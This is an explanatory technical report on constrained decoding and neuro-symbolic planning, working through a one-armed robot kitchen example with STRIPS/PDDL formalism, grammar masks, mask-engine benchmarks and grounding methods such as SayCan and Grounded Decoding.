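# Constrained decoding and neuro-symbolic methods for keeping language-model plans consistent with a world model

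## Plans, world models and how a language model writes a plan

Constrained decoding and neuro-symbolic planning are techniques for keeping a language model's plans consistent with a world model. A world model here is an explicit description of the objects in a setting, the facts that can be true of them, and what each action requires and changes. Elsewhere, the phrase often means a neural network that predicts what will happen next. In constrained decoding, a program forbids or reweights possible next words according to a formal rule as the language model writes. Neuro-symbolic methods are a wider family that includes any combination of a neural network with explicit rules or formal reasoning.

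Such techniques are needed because people now use language models to write plans for household robots and for software agents that call tools such as booking or payment systems. These plans usually read well, but some of them are impossible. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. A plan may mention an object that the robot has never observed, or a robot that has observed everything correctly may still attempt an action that it cannot perform at that moment.

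### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, units that are often parts of words. Llama 3, a model from Meta with freely downloadable weights, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them. At each step the network takes in all the text so far, including the user's request, and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole plan x₁, …, xₙ, given a request c, is therefore a product:

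p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

No factor in this product explicitly includes the state, the set of facts that hold at a given moment. The network may well compute something about the state internally, but only from its input, and nothing forces the next token to be consistent with the result.

A one-armed robot stands within reach of a cup and a closed dishwasher, and someone asks a language model for a plan to put the cup in the dishwasher. A natural answer is to pick up the cup, open the dishwasher and put the cup in. Each step is a likely continuation of the one before, and the plan would work for a person with two hands. The robot cannot follow it, because it cannot open the door while its only hand is holding the cup. By the time the model reaches the second step, it has already generated the tokens for picking up the cup, and ordinary decoding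 never goes back to change them. The example is adapted from *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which a small model tried to put dishes into a dishwasher that was still closed. In that paper's experiments, a plan for a typical household task had seven or eight actions and took about 43 tokens, so the model makes five or six separate token choices for each action.

Language models make some planning errors because people leave details out when they write. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on simulated household chores and called this reporting bias. For the task of serving a meal, every model set the goal of a chicken on the table, but the simulator required a chicken on a plate. Models also gave seated characters tasks without first having them stand up, a step people rarely write down.

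Newer models write a long passage of reasoning before they give the plan, so they can try an order of steps, find a conflict and start again. This helps a great deal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) found that the best of these models solved more competition-style tasks than the strongest classical planner they tested. A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan in a formal world model without a language model. Language models still lack two guarantees that planning researchers care about. Soundness means that every plan a program returns is correct, and completeness means that it will find a plan whenever one exists.

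### States, actions and goals

Planning researchers specify exactly what makes a plan impossible using a scheme that goes back to STRIPS, a program Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at SRI International in 1971. A state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be in the state before the action can be taken, and effects, the facts that the action adds to or deletes from the state. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end of the plan.

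In the kitchen, the starting state is {hand-empty, on-counter(cup), is-closed(dishwasher)} and the goal is {in(cup, dishwasher)}. The robot has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds | Facts it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(dishwasher) | hand-empty, is-closed(dishwasher) | is-open(dishwasher) | is-closed(dishwasher) |
| grab(cup) | hand-empty, on-counter(cup) | holding(cup) | hand-empty, on-counter(cup) |
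| put-in(cup, dishwasher) | holding(cup), is-open(dishwasher) | in(cup, dishwasher), hand-empty | holding(cup) |
| put-down(cup) | holding(cup) | on-counter(cup), hand-empty | holding(cup) |

Write pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for the preconditions, added facts and deleted facts of an action a. The actions that the robot can take in a state s, its applicable actions, are those whose preconditions all belong to s:

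A(s) = {a : pre(a) ⊆ s}

Taking an applicable action a removes the deleted facts and puts in the added ones, which gives the successor state:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

At the start, A(s) contains open(dishwasher) and grab(cup). If the robot opens the door, the formula removes is-closed(dishwasher) and adds is-open(dishwasher). The hand is still empty and the cup is still on the counter, so the robot can grab the cup and then put it in the dishwasher. These three actions form the shortest plan.

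Suppose instead that the robot grabs the cup first. The new state is {holding(cup), is-closed(dishwasher)}. The robot needs an empty hand to open the dishwasher and an open door to put the cup in, so the only applicable action is to put the cup down again. It then opens the door, grabs the cup a second time and puts it in. The early grab was legal, but it made the plan five steps long instead of three.

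The standard notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998, mainly so that planning programs could compete on the same problems. In PDDL the action of putting something in looks like this:

```
(:action put-in
  :parameters (?x - item ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (is-open ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?x ?c)
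               (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

The names with question marks are blanks that any object of the stated type can fill. Filling them with the cup and the dishwasher gives the grounded action put-in(cup, dishwasher). An effect with "not" in front deletes a fact, and any other effect adds one. A PDDL description consists of a domain file, which holds the types, kinds of fact and actions shared by a class of tasks, and a problem file, which lists the objects, starting state and goal of one task. Adding a second cup to the counter, for example, changes only the problem file.

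Basic PDDL assumes that the starting state is fully known, that every action has exactly the effects listed, and that nothing changes unless the planning agent acts. Later versions and extensions add numbers, durations and chance.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of grounded actions, γ is a transition function that gives the successor state whenever an action is applicable, s₀ is the starting state, and G is the set of states in which the goal holds. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is valid if each action a_t is applicable in the state s_{t−1} produced by the earlier actions, and successful if it is valid and the final state s_T belongs to G.

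The literature does not agree on these two words. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a plan "executable" where this report calls it "valid", and they reserve "valid" for plans that also reach the goal, as do Corrêa and colleagues. The distinction matters more than the labels, because a plan that is valid in this report's sense can still miss the goal. With four actions, the kitchen has 4³ = 64 possible three-step plans. Four of them are valid, but only one puts the cup in the dishwasher. The other three end with the cup back on the counter or in the robot's hand.

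To check any one of the 64, a program starts from s₀, applies the two formulas at each step, and tests the final state, so the work grows only in proportion to the plan's length. Finding a plan can be much harder. For problems in the STRIPS form, deciding whether any successful plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size, and no known method is fast in every case. It can therefore make sense to have a language model propose a plan and a simple program check it.

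### Four levels of consistency

A plan can fail against a world model in four ways: its text may be malformed, it may name objects or actions that are not in the model, it may include an action that is not applicable when its turn comes, or it may not reach the goal.

A program that drives a robot needs a list of actions in a fixed format. If the model writes "First, I would open the dishwasher", or drops the closing bracket in grab(cup), the program can't run the output, even if the idea is sensible. A well-formed plan may still contain open(cupboard) when the kitchen has no cupboard, or rinse(cup) when the robot has no such skill. It may also use real names in the wrong places, as in put-in(dishwasher, cup), which the types in PDDL can catch. Small models fairly often get the format wrong or misuse names. Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, on BEHAVIOR,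 a benchmark of simulated chores, and found malformed arguments in 9% of its outputs and nonexistent objects in 15%.

By 2024, stronger models had largely stopped making such errors on that benchmark, and most of their remaining errors were violated preconditions. The plan "grab, open, put in" fails in this way, because every name in it is real but the second action is inapplicable. Li and colleagues distinguish several forms of this error. In the kitchen example, grabbing the cup and putting it in without opening the door would be a missing step, and opening a door that is already open would be a superfluous step. On 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, GPT-4o named a nonexistent object once and left out a necessary step 36 times, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, left out a necessary step 6 times.

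Later measurements also show stronger models making fewer planning errors. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) reports that plans for calling software tools still failed validation after one repair attempt in 23% of turns for gpt-oss-20b, 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found logic errors, which include missing prerequisites and impossible orderings, in 6.3% of GPT-5's complete plans and 38.1% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-VL-30B. Their figures are weaker evidence because another language model graded the plans and no program simulated them.

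A plan can pass all these tests and achieve nothing. In the kitchen, the plan "open, grab, put down" is valid but leaves the cup where it started. Yidou-Weng and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to write well-formed actions but imposed no other rule. On 342 tasks in VirtualHome, another household simulator, 97.3% of the plans ran to the end without an error, but only 1.4% reached the goal. The model had drifted towards the shortest text that the format allowed, and very short plans seldom break a precondition. A high rate of valid plans is therefore weak evidence of good planning unless the rate of successful plans is given too. Valid plans can also have subtler faults. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* also compares plans from a language model with plans from an explicit search. The search led by 9.8 percentage points even on tasks where the language model never produced an invalid plan.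 Where tools depended on earlier changes of state, much of this lead came from model plans that passed validation but had extra or misordered steps.

For a complete plan that must run exactly as written, the levels are nested, because the plan cannot reach the goal if it includes an impossible action. An agent that acts as it goes can still reach the goal after attempting an impossible action, because the environment may reject the action and let the agent try another. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 200 tool-use tasks with an unchecked plan. It completed 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls, so in at least 47% of all runs the agent completed the task despite making an invalid call.

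Whether that counts as a failure depends on the consequences of a mistake. A rejected database query is harmless, but a robot that pushes a cup against a closed door may break the cup, and a payment sent before the order exists may be hard to undo. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues took the strict view in their tests and ended an episode at the first inapplicable action, reasoning that such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a deployed system. A misspelt or ill-formed call only produced an error message, since any interface can safely reject it.

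### Where a method can step in

A program can apply the world model while the language model is still writing the plan. Before each token, the program works out which continuations the rules allow and uses a mask to set the probability of all the others to zero. Rules about format ensure only that the text is well formed, but a program that also tracks the state can ensure that the actions are applicable. For example, after the robot grabs the cup in the kitchen while the door is closed, the program would let the model write only put-down(cup) as the next action. The program needs access to the model's probabilities at every token.

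Other methods check the plan only after the model has written it, by simulating it with a plan checker. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes how VAL, the most common checker, identifies the first action whose preconditions fail. The model can then use that information to try again. This works with any model that returns text, but each new attempt requires another round of generation and may contain a new error.

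The remaining option is to have the language model translate the request into PDDL and let a classical planner find the steps. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, call this using the model as a formalizer rather than as a planner. A sound planner orders the steps correctly for the problem as translated, but the translation may contain errors. If it leaves out the rule that opening needs an empty hand, the planner may return the plan grab, open, put in.

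## Blocking tokens that break a grammar

The simplest rules to enforce while a language model writes are about the form of the text. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. Grammar-constrained decoding masks every token that would break the grammar. PICARD (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) and Synchromesh (Poesia and colleagues, 2022) used early versions of it for database queries and other code. Commercial services now commonly offer it. For example, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a setting that uses it to keep tool-call inputs in a declared format.

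A grammar for plans in the kitchen needs only a few rules:

```
plan      ::= "[" action ("," action)* "]"
action    ::= "open(" container ")"
            | "grab(" item ")"
            | "put-in(" item "," container ")"
            | "put-down(" item ")"
item      ::= "cup"
container ::= "dishwasher"
```

Quoted text appears verbatim in the plan. Unquoted names refer to further rules, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and the star allows zero or more repeats. The grammar accepts [open(dishwasher),grab(cup)] but rejects [wash(cup)], [open(cup)] and "First, I would open the dishwasher".

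### One masked step

Before generation starts, the program compiles the grammar into a parser, which reads text from left to right and keeps track of its position in the rules. After "[open(dishwasher)", for instance, only a comma or a closing square bracket can follow. At each step the program uses the parser's position to find the tokens that keep the text completable. Write x for the text so far, V for the vocabulary and L for the set of strings that the grammar accepts. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the allowed tokens in this way:

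M(x) = {v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some string y}

The mask then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If p is the model's own distribution, with the user's request left out of the notation, the new distribution is

q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Z(x) if v ∈ M(x), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(x) is the sum of p(u | x) over all the allowed tokens u.

Suppose the model has written the opening bracket and gives "open" a probability of 0.5, "wash" 0.3 and "grab" 0.2. The kitchen has no action called "wash", so Z is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The probability of "open" becomes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and that of "grab" becomes 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The program samples one of the two, appends it to the text, moves the parser forward and starts again. It allows the end-of-output token only when the text is a complete plan, so the model cannot stop after "[open(".

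In practice, engines work on logits, the raw scores that the network produces before converting them into probabilities. They set the logit of each forbidden token to minus infinity, so the usual conversion gives those tokens zero probability and rescales the rest. The formula fails if Z is zero, so *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) assumes that at least one allowed token always has positive probability. A network gives nearly every token some small probability, but another filter can break this assumption, for example if it keeps only the few most likely tokens and none of them is allowed.

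The mask does not change the ratio between the probabilities of allowed tokens, so "open" is still 2.5 times as likely as "grab". But it can still override the model heavily. If "wash" had a probability of 0.98 and "open" and "grab" had 0.01 each, blocking "wash" would make the program choose between the other two with equal probability. Many small corrections of this kind can also distort the probabilities of whole plans, which is covered in a later section.

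### Tokens that straddle the rules

A grammar's rules refer to characters, but the model chooses tokens, which often don't line up with the grammar's units. A vocabulary may contain the token "),", which closes one action and begins the separator before the next, or "put", which could begin either of two action names. The program therefore has to run all of a token's characters through the parser and keep the token only if the parser rejects none of them.

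For a simple grammar, the parser can be a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, write the rule for this case as

M(q) = {v ∈ V : δ*(q, τ(v)) ≠ ⊥}

where q is the automaton's current state, τ(v) is the text of token v, δ* gives the state after the automaton has read all of that text, and ⊥ is the rejecting state. After the opening bracket in the kitchen, "open", "op" and "put" would all pass if the vocabulary contains them. "Wash" fails at its first character and "opens" at its last. This rule agrees with the definition of M(x) as long as the automaton can still reach an accepting state from every state other than ⊥. Otherwise the mask could let the model into a dead end.

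The same text can also come from several token sequences. A model could write "open" as one token or as "op" followed by "en", and the mask permits both, though the model will have seen one far more often in training. *GRID* (2026), a paper on generating database queries, points out that two different tokens can have the same spelling, so the mask has to cover token numbers rather than spellings. Some tokenizers split a single accented or non-Latin character across several tokens. This caused some wrong rejections in Li and colleagues' stack-classification paper, because one component assumed that every character fits inside a token. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) avoids that assumption by defining the mask over bytes, the units in which computers store characters.

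### Regular expressions, context-free grammars and JSON schemas

A regular expression is a pattern built from fixed text, alternatives and repeats. Regular expressions describe exactly the sets of strings that finite automata can recognize. The kitchen grammar can be written as a regular expression because none of its rules refers back to itself, so the rules can be substituted into each other until a single pattern is left. A regular expression can also require two digits after a decimal point or limit a plan to ten actions. It cannot describe nesting of unlimited depth, because a finite automaton cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets.

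Branches in a plan can be nested. A robot might need to test whether the dishwasher is open, follow one of two sub-plans, and make further tests inside each. A context-free grammar can describe such plans because its rules can refer to themselves. Its parser is usually a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. The parser pushes a symbol onto the stack when a branch opens and removes it when the branch closes.

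JSON Schema is a language for describing data in JSON, a common text format made of named fields and nested lists. A schema can require certain fields, fix the type of each value, list the permitted values, limit the length of a list or give a pattern that a string must match. Developers usually declare a tool's arguments this way, and a plan can be a JSON list in which each item has a field for the action and a field for the object. An engine has to translate the schema into an automaton or a grammar before it can compute masks. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who explained that the company converts each new schema into a context-free grammar on first use and supports only part of JSON Schema to keep the service fast. A context-free grammar cannot express some schema rules at all, such as a rule that no item in a list may occur twice when the items can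 be arbitrary strings.

How much a constraint helps depends on how specific it is. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide distinguishes a mode that ensures only valid JSON from one that also enforces the developer's schema. Li and colleagues' stack-classification paper compared these two levels on about 100 requests, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected JSON object. Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion parameters, got 55.6% right without constraints, 56.6% with the general JSON grammar and 68.7% with a grammar for the specific schema. Gemma 3 270M, about a quarter of that size, went from 28.3% to 29.3% and then to 56.6%. Both models could already write JSON, but they often missed the required fields and types. On database queries, where most of the difficulty lies in the content, a grammar for the query language raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy only from 23.1% to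 24.9%.

### Computing the mask fast enough

The obvious way to build a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary with the parser. For Llama 3, this means about 128,000 tests before each output token. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) gives the worst case for a general context-free parser as O(|V|·n³), where |V| is the vocabulary size and n is the length of the text. In *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an eight-billion-parameter model took about 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without any constraint, so a mask that takes 10 milliseconds to build slows generation noticeably unless other work runs in parallel.

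Before generation starts, Outlines, which Willard and Louf introduced in 2023, compiles a schema into a finite automaton and computes the allowed tokens for its states. During generation, it only looks them up. The drawback is that compilation delays the start of generation. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the median compilation time was between 3.5 and 8 seconds, depending on the collection of schemas.

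A pushdown automaton's stack can take unlimited forms, so no program can store a mask for each one. *XGrammar* (Dong et al., 2024) avoids this problem by dividing the vocabulary. For most tokens, the parser's immediate position determines whether they are allowed, so the engine stores those answers in advance. The rest depend on what is deeper in the stack, so the engine checks them during generation. For example, the token "))" is allowed only if at least two brackets are open.

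The engine llguidance does little work in advance and instead makes the run-time check fast. It arranges the vocabulary as a trie, a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Once the parser has rejected "w" in the kitchen, the engine can skip "wash", "wipe" and everything else on that branch. llguidance uses an Earley parser, which keeps a list of all the partly matched rules at each position and can handle any context-free grammar.

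Agents that call tools add a further difficulty because the available tools, and therefore the grammar, change from one request to the next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests, each with a random selection from 1,908 tools. No complete grammar occurred twice, but with 500 tools per request, 95.6% of the grammars' components had occurred before. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for components and reuses them across grammars. It also postpones much of the computation until the model reaches the relevant part of a grammar. On tool-calling tasks it compiled in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar. The engine lets the model write freely until the model produces a tag that opens a tool call, then imposes the grammar for that tool's arguments. The model can therefore reason without constraints before the call, which can affect accuracy,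 as discussed in a later section.

The stack-classification method, PSC, removes the run-time checks altogether. Its inventors proved that the stacks on which a given token is legal always form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognize them. PSC combines the automata for all tokens into one. At each step this automaton reads the stack once, and the state in which it ends points to a finished mask. Li and colleagues' stack-classification paper reports these average times per mask with the Llama 3 vocabulary:

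| Engine | Grammar of the Java programming language | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 ms | 26 ms |
| llguidance | 1.4 ms | 0.07 ms |
| PSC | 0.0024 ms | 0.0023 ms |

PSC gets this speed by preprocessing the grammar. Preprocessing can take a long time for a complex grammar, so PSC suits grammars that many requests share.

Other tests rank the engines differently. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, measured 0.0058 milliseconds per mask for XGrammar and 0.07 to 0.14 for llguidance when the model only had to choose one string from a list. XGrammar was more than ten times as fast as llguidance on this task, but hundreds of times slower than llguidance in the PSC tests. A likely reason is that a list has very few tokens whose legality depends on a deep stack, while a programming language has many. The PSC tests also used a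 newer version of XGrammar with a different parser. Each of these papers compares rival engines against its own method, and their results differ, so no single table should be read as a general ranking.

The grammars that planning needs now add little to generation time. In the XGrammar-2 tests with models of up to eight billion parameters, tool calls took at most 6% longer with the constraint than without it. Constraints can also save time. After "[open(", the kitchen grammar allows only "dishwasher)", so an engine can append it without running the network for each token. In tests by Geng and colleagues on function-calling schemas, the Guidance engine used this method to cut the median time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds.

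An agent may have thousands of tools, and a schema that lists all their names can be too long for some services. Xu and Bouyarmane note that OpenAI's service accepted at most 1,000 listed values in a schema, while Google's Gemini failed at about 120. Their own engine stores the names in a trie and works out in one pass which tokens are allowed at each point. It compiled a list of 100,000 names in 67 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for XGrammar.

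### How much of a schema an engine enforces

A mask can enforce only the rules that the engine has translated correctly. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on almost 10,000 schemas from real software. For each schema, they recorded whether the engine accepted it and whether the output complied with it.

Without constraints, Llama 3.2 1B complied with function-call schemas 90% of the time, and the open-source engines raised this to between 93% and 96%. On large schemas with 100 to 500 fields, compliance was 13% without constraints, 41% with Guidance and 3% with Outlines, largely because Outlines timed out. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of these large schemas, but its output complied with all of those.

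The engines also failed in different ways. Geng and colleagues ran the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories, but in 38 it allowed some output that the schema forbids. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories and allowed forbidden output in just one. A compile failure is easier to deal with, because a developer whose schema compiles will assume that the engine enforces all of it. The benchmark comes from the Guidance project's own repository, and its ranking may no longer hold because it dates from January 2025.

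A newer test suggests that the masks are reliable and that the weak point is translating a schema into a grammar. Li and colleagues' stack-classification paper selected 1,000 schemas for which a translation already worked. Four of the five engines correctly classified at least 99.6% of the valid and invalid examples, while the fifth, Formatron, stopped responding. A list of actions with a few named arguments uses only the simplest features of JSON Schema, but checking the finished text with an ordinary validator takes almost no compute and would catch a rule that the engine had silently dropped.

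### A grammar for robot commands

Yi and colleagues used a grammar to let a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, control a robot arm directly. At each step the model looks at pictures from the arm's cameras and writes one line such as

```
0|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,+6.00|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,+0.00|+1.00
```

The opening 0 means the task is not finished. The next four numbers give a direction and a distance in centimetres, here six centimetres straight ahead. The four after that give a rotation by axis and angle, here none, and the last number sets how far the gripper should open. The robot carries out the command, the cameras take new pictures, and the model writes another line.

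The grammar fixes the order of the fields and the separators. It also requires a plus or minus sign before every number except the opening digit, and exactly two digits after each decimal point. A finite automaton is enough to enforce these rules. The grammar restricts nothing else. It allows a distance of −6.00, although a distance cannot be negative, and a gripper position of +9.00, although 1.00 already means fully open. It also allows any number of digits before the decimal point, so a command to move 50 metres is well formed.

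These matters are left to the prompt, which explains the axes and units, specifies directions of length one, gives the gripper's range and instructs the model to report the task as finished only when the images show that it is. Ordinary software rescales any direction that does not have length one. A stricter grammar could have ruled out negative distances and impossible gripper settings, but no grammar for the text alone could determine whether the task is finished, since that depends on the scene.

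Even this limited grammar had a large effect on a small model. Yi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on robot demonstrations and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The model succeeded in 72.7% of episodes without the grammar and 83.3% with it. The gain was 15 percentage points on tasks that vary the objects but less than 6 on long tasks, where the model still failed more than a third of the time with the grammar. Those failures came from well-formed commands that moved the arm to the wrong place or did the wrong thing.

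In a separate experiment, a larger model, Qwen-3.8-27B, succeeded in 79.4% of trials on six simple tasks with a real arm, without any robot training. Removing either the coordinate axes drawn onto the camera image or the measured distance to the nearest surface made it fail every trial. The model needs such information to choose useful numbers, and a rule about signs and decimal places cannot supply it.

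### What the guarantee covers

An engine is exact if its masks always match the definition of M(x). With an exact engine, every finished output belongs to the grammar, whatever the model or prompt. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that this does not guarantee that generation ends or that the result is correct in meaning.

Services cap the number of tokens in a response, so a plan may stop at "[open(dishwasher),grab(", which a robot cannot execute even though every token was legal. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* promises output that matches the schema only if nothing interrupts the response and the model does not refuse the request. A model may also never finish a plan. The kitchen grammar allows another action after every comma, so the model could repeat "open(dishwasher)" until it reaches the cap. In the comments that Willison quotes, Sanders described such endless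 but technically valid output as rarer than ordinary formatting errors but more catastrophic, because the user waits and pays for the whole response.

Limiting the number of actions solves this problem. With at most ten actions, the longest plan that the kitchen grammar accepts has 231 characters. Every token adds at least one character, so the model must finish within 232 tokens, including the end marker, and a token cap at least that high never cuts a plan short. However, the model cannot write a plan for a task that needs more than ten actions.

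The kitchen grammar also has no string for "there is no cup here", so a model that would have given that answer has to write a plan instead, unless the developer extends the grammar to allow declining the task.

The grammar's largest gap is that it cannot tell whether a well-formed plan is valid. It doesn't encode preconditions or effects, so it accepts all 64 of the kitchen's three-step plans, including the 60 the robot cannot carry out.

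## Restricting plans to objects and skills that exist

The kitchen grammar rules out open(cupboard) only because its author listed a single container. The objects in a real kitchen change, as when someone brings in a second cup or takes the dishwasher away for repair. To keep invented names out of a plan, a program needs a current list of the robot's skills and the objects around it. Researchers have applied such lists at three points: after the model has written a step, when the program selects a whole step, and as the model generates each token.

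### Mapping each step to the nearest permitted action

In early 2022, language models could already write plans that people found sensible, but most of these plans could not run in simulators. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked GPT-3 to plan 88 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task. On average, they approved 77.9% of GPT-3's plans, compared with 70.1% of plans that other people had written in the simulator's restricted vocabulary. Only 7.8% of GPT-3's plans could run in the simulator. Some steps used a verb that was not valid for the object, such as "open TV" for "switch on TV", and others packed several actions into one sentence.

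The remedy was to let the model write freely and translate each step afterwards. Huang and colleagues listed every combination of action and object that the simulator allows, 47,522 in all. A second, smaller network, f, turns any phrase into a vector, and phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity between a written phrase w and a permitted action a is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

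C(w, a) = f(w) · f(a) / (‖f(w)‖ ‖f(a)‖)

At each step, GPT-3 writes several candidate phrases. The program scores every pair of phrase and permitted action by C(w, a) + β·P(w), where P(w) is the average log-probability that GPT-3 gave to the phrase's tokens and β is a weight. It appends the action from the highest-scoring pair to the text in place of the original phrase, so GPT-3 continues from a step that the simulator recognizes. The plan ends if the best score is below a cut-off. With the full method, 73.1% of plans were valid, compared with 40.1% when the program translated them only after GPT-3 had finished.

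However, fewer plans made sense to people. Approval of GPT-3's plans fell from 77.9% to 66.1%. With Codex, a related OpenAI model trained on code, the share of valid plans rose from 18.1% to 78.6%, while approval fell from 64.9% to 54.9%. The standard errors on these approval rates are between five and eight points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it was similar for both models. The drop had two main causes. A compound phrase such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" has no single counterpart on the list, and the cut-off ended some plans too early, partly because the simulator lacked actions that the task needed.

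The list also covered everything in the simulator, including objects that were not in the room. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (Gramopadhye and Szafir, 2022) extended the method to take account of the objects actually present. For each object named in a step, the program finds the closest name in the scene. It then adds terms to the step's score for the quality of that match, for how related the object is to those already in the plan, and for its distance from the objects used in the previous step. On 100 tasks with GPT-2 Large, which is older and much smaller than GPT-3, the share of steps that ran before a plan failed rose from 16.4% with the original method to 50.8%. Correctness, measured by comparing the changes a plan makes to the scene with those of a human-written plan, rose from 33.3% to 49.0%. The abstract describes the first gain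 as a 310% improvement, but 50.8 is 3.1 times 16.4, an increase of 210%. Neither result can be compared with those from the GPT-3 tests, which used different measures.

Text similarity works best when the model writes short, simple steps. In Gramopadhye and Szafir's tests, 32.0% of GPT-2 XL's steps ran, compared with 49.8% for the smaller GPT-2 Large. This was because GPT-2 XL often wrote steps like "grab a shampoo bottle and get in the shower" that matched nothing on the list.

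### Scoring a fixed list of skills

A program can avoid translation altogether by never letting the model write the step. In SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, developed at Google, the language model only rates skills from a list. The robot had 551 of them, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". For each skill k, the program computes

score(k) = p(description of k | c) · p(k succeeds | s)

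where c is the request together with the steps taken so far and s is the current state as the robot's sensors show it. The first factor measures usefulness. It is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of the plan. The second measures feasibility and comes from a network trained on the robot's attempts at each skill, with a reward of one for success and zero for failure. Its output therefore approximates the chance of success. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, the program appends its description to the text, and the scoring starts again until "done" wins.

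The skill "pick up the apple" stays on the list when no apple is in view, but its feasibility should then be low. Ahn and colleagues tested the method in a mock kitchen with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Three people rated whether the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction, and a plan counted as correct if two of them said they would.

| Method | All 101 instructions | 11 instructions that depend on the robot's starting situation |
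|---|---|---|
| Usefulness times feasibility | 84% | 64% |
| Usefulness only | 67% | 18% |
| Free text mapped to the nearest skill | 74% | 36% |

The second column covers requests such as putting a can on the counter when the robot may already have completed part of the task. The request doesn't include this information, so the feasibility estimates helped most there. Ahn and colleagues still attributed 35% of all errors to the feasibility network and the rest to the language model, which often ended long tasks too early.

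### Weighting tokens by what the robot can do

SayCan has to score every skill before every step, which becomes slow when skills and objects combine into thousands of options. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, applied the same multiplication to tokens. If x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens of a command, the combined distribution is

q(x₁, …, xₙ | c, s) ∝ ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) · g(x₁, …, xₜ, s)

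The first factor is the language model's probability for the next token. The second, g, comes from a grounded model, which is any model or rule that can score the command so far against the state of the world. It might be an object detector, a robot's feasibility network or a hand-written safety rule, and the scores from several can be multiplied together. The grounded model has to score unfinished commands. "Pick up the" should score well if the robot can pick up anything at all, because whether the command is possible depends on the object named next.

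This removes the need for a list, so the robot can receive any command that the model can phrase. It also uses much less computation than SayCan. In a direct comparison, Grounded Decoding succeeded on 50% of tasks with greedy decoding, which always takes the best-scoring token, and on 60% with beam search, which keeps several partial commands as candidates. SayCan succeeded on 64% but used about 114 times as many tokens as greedy decoding and 26 times as many as beam search.

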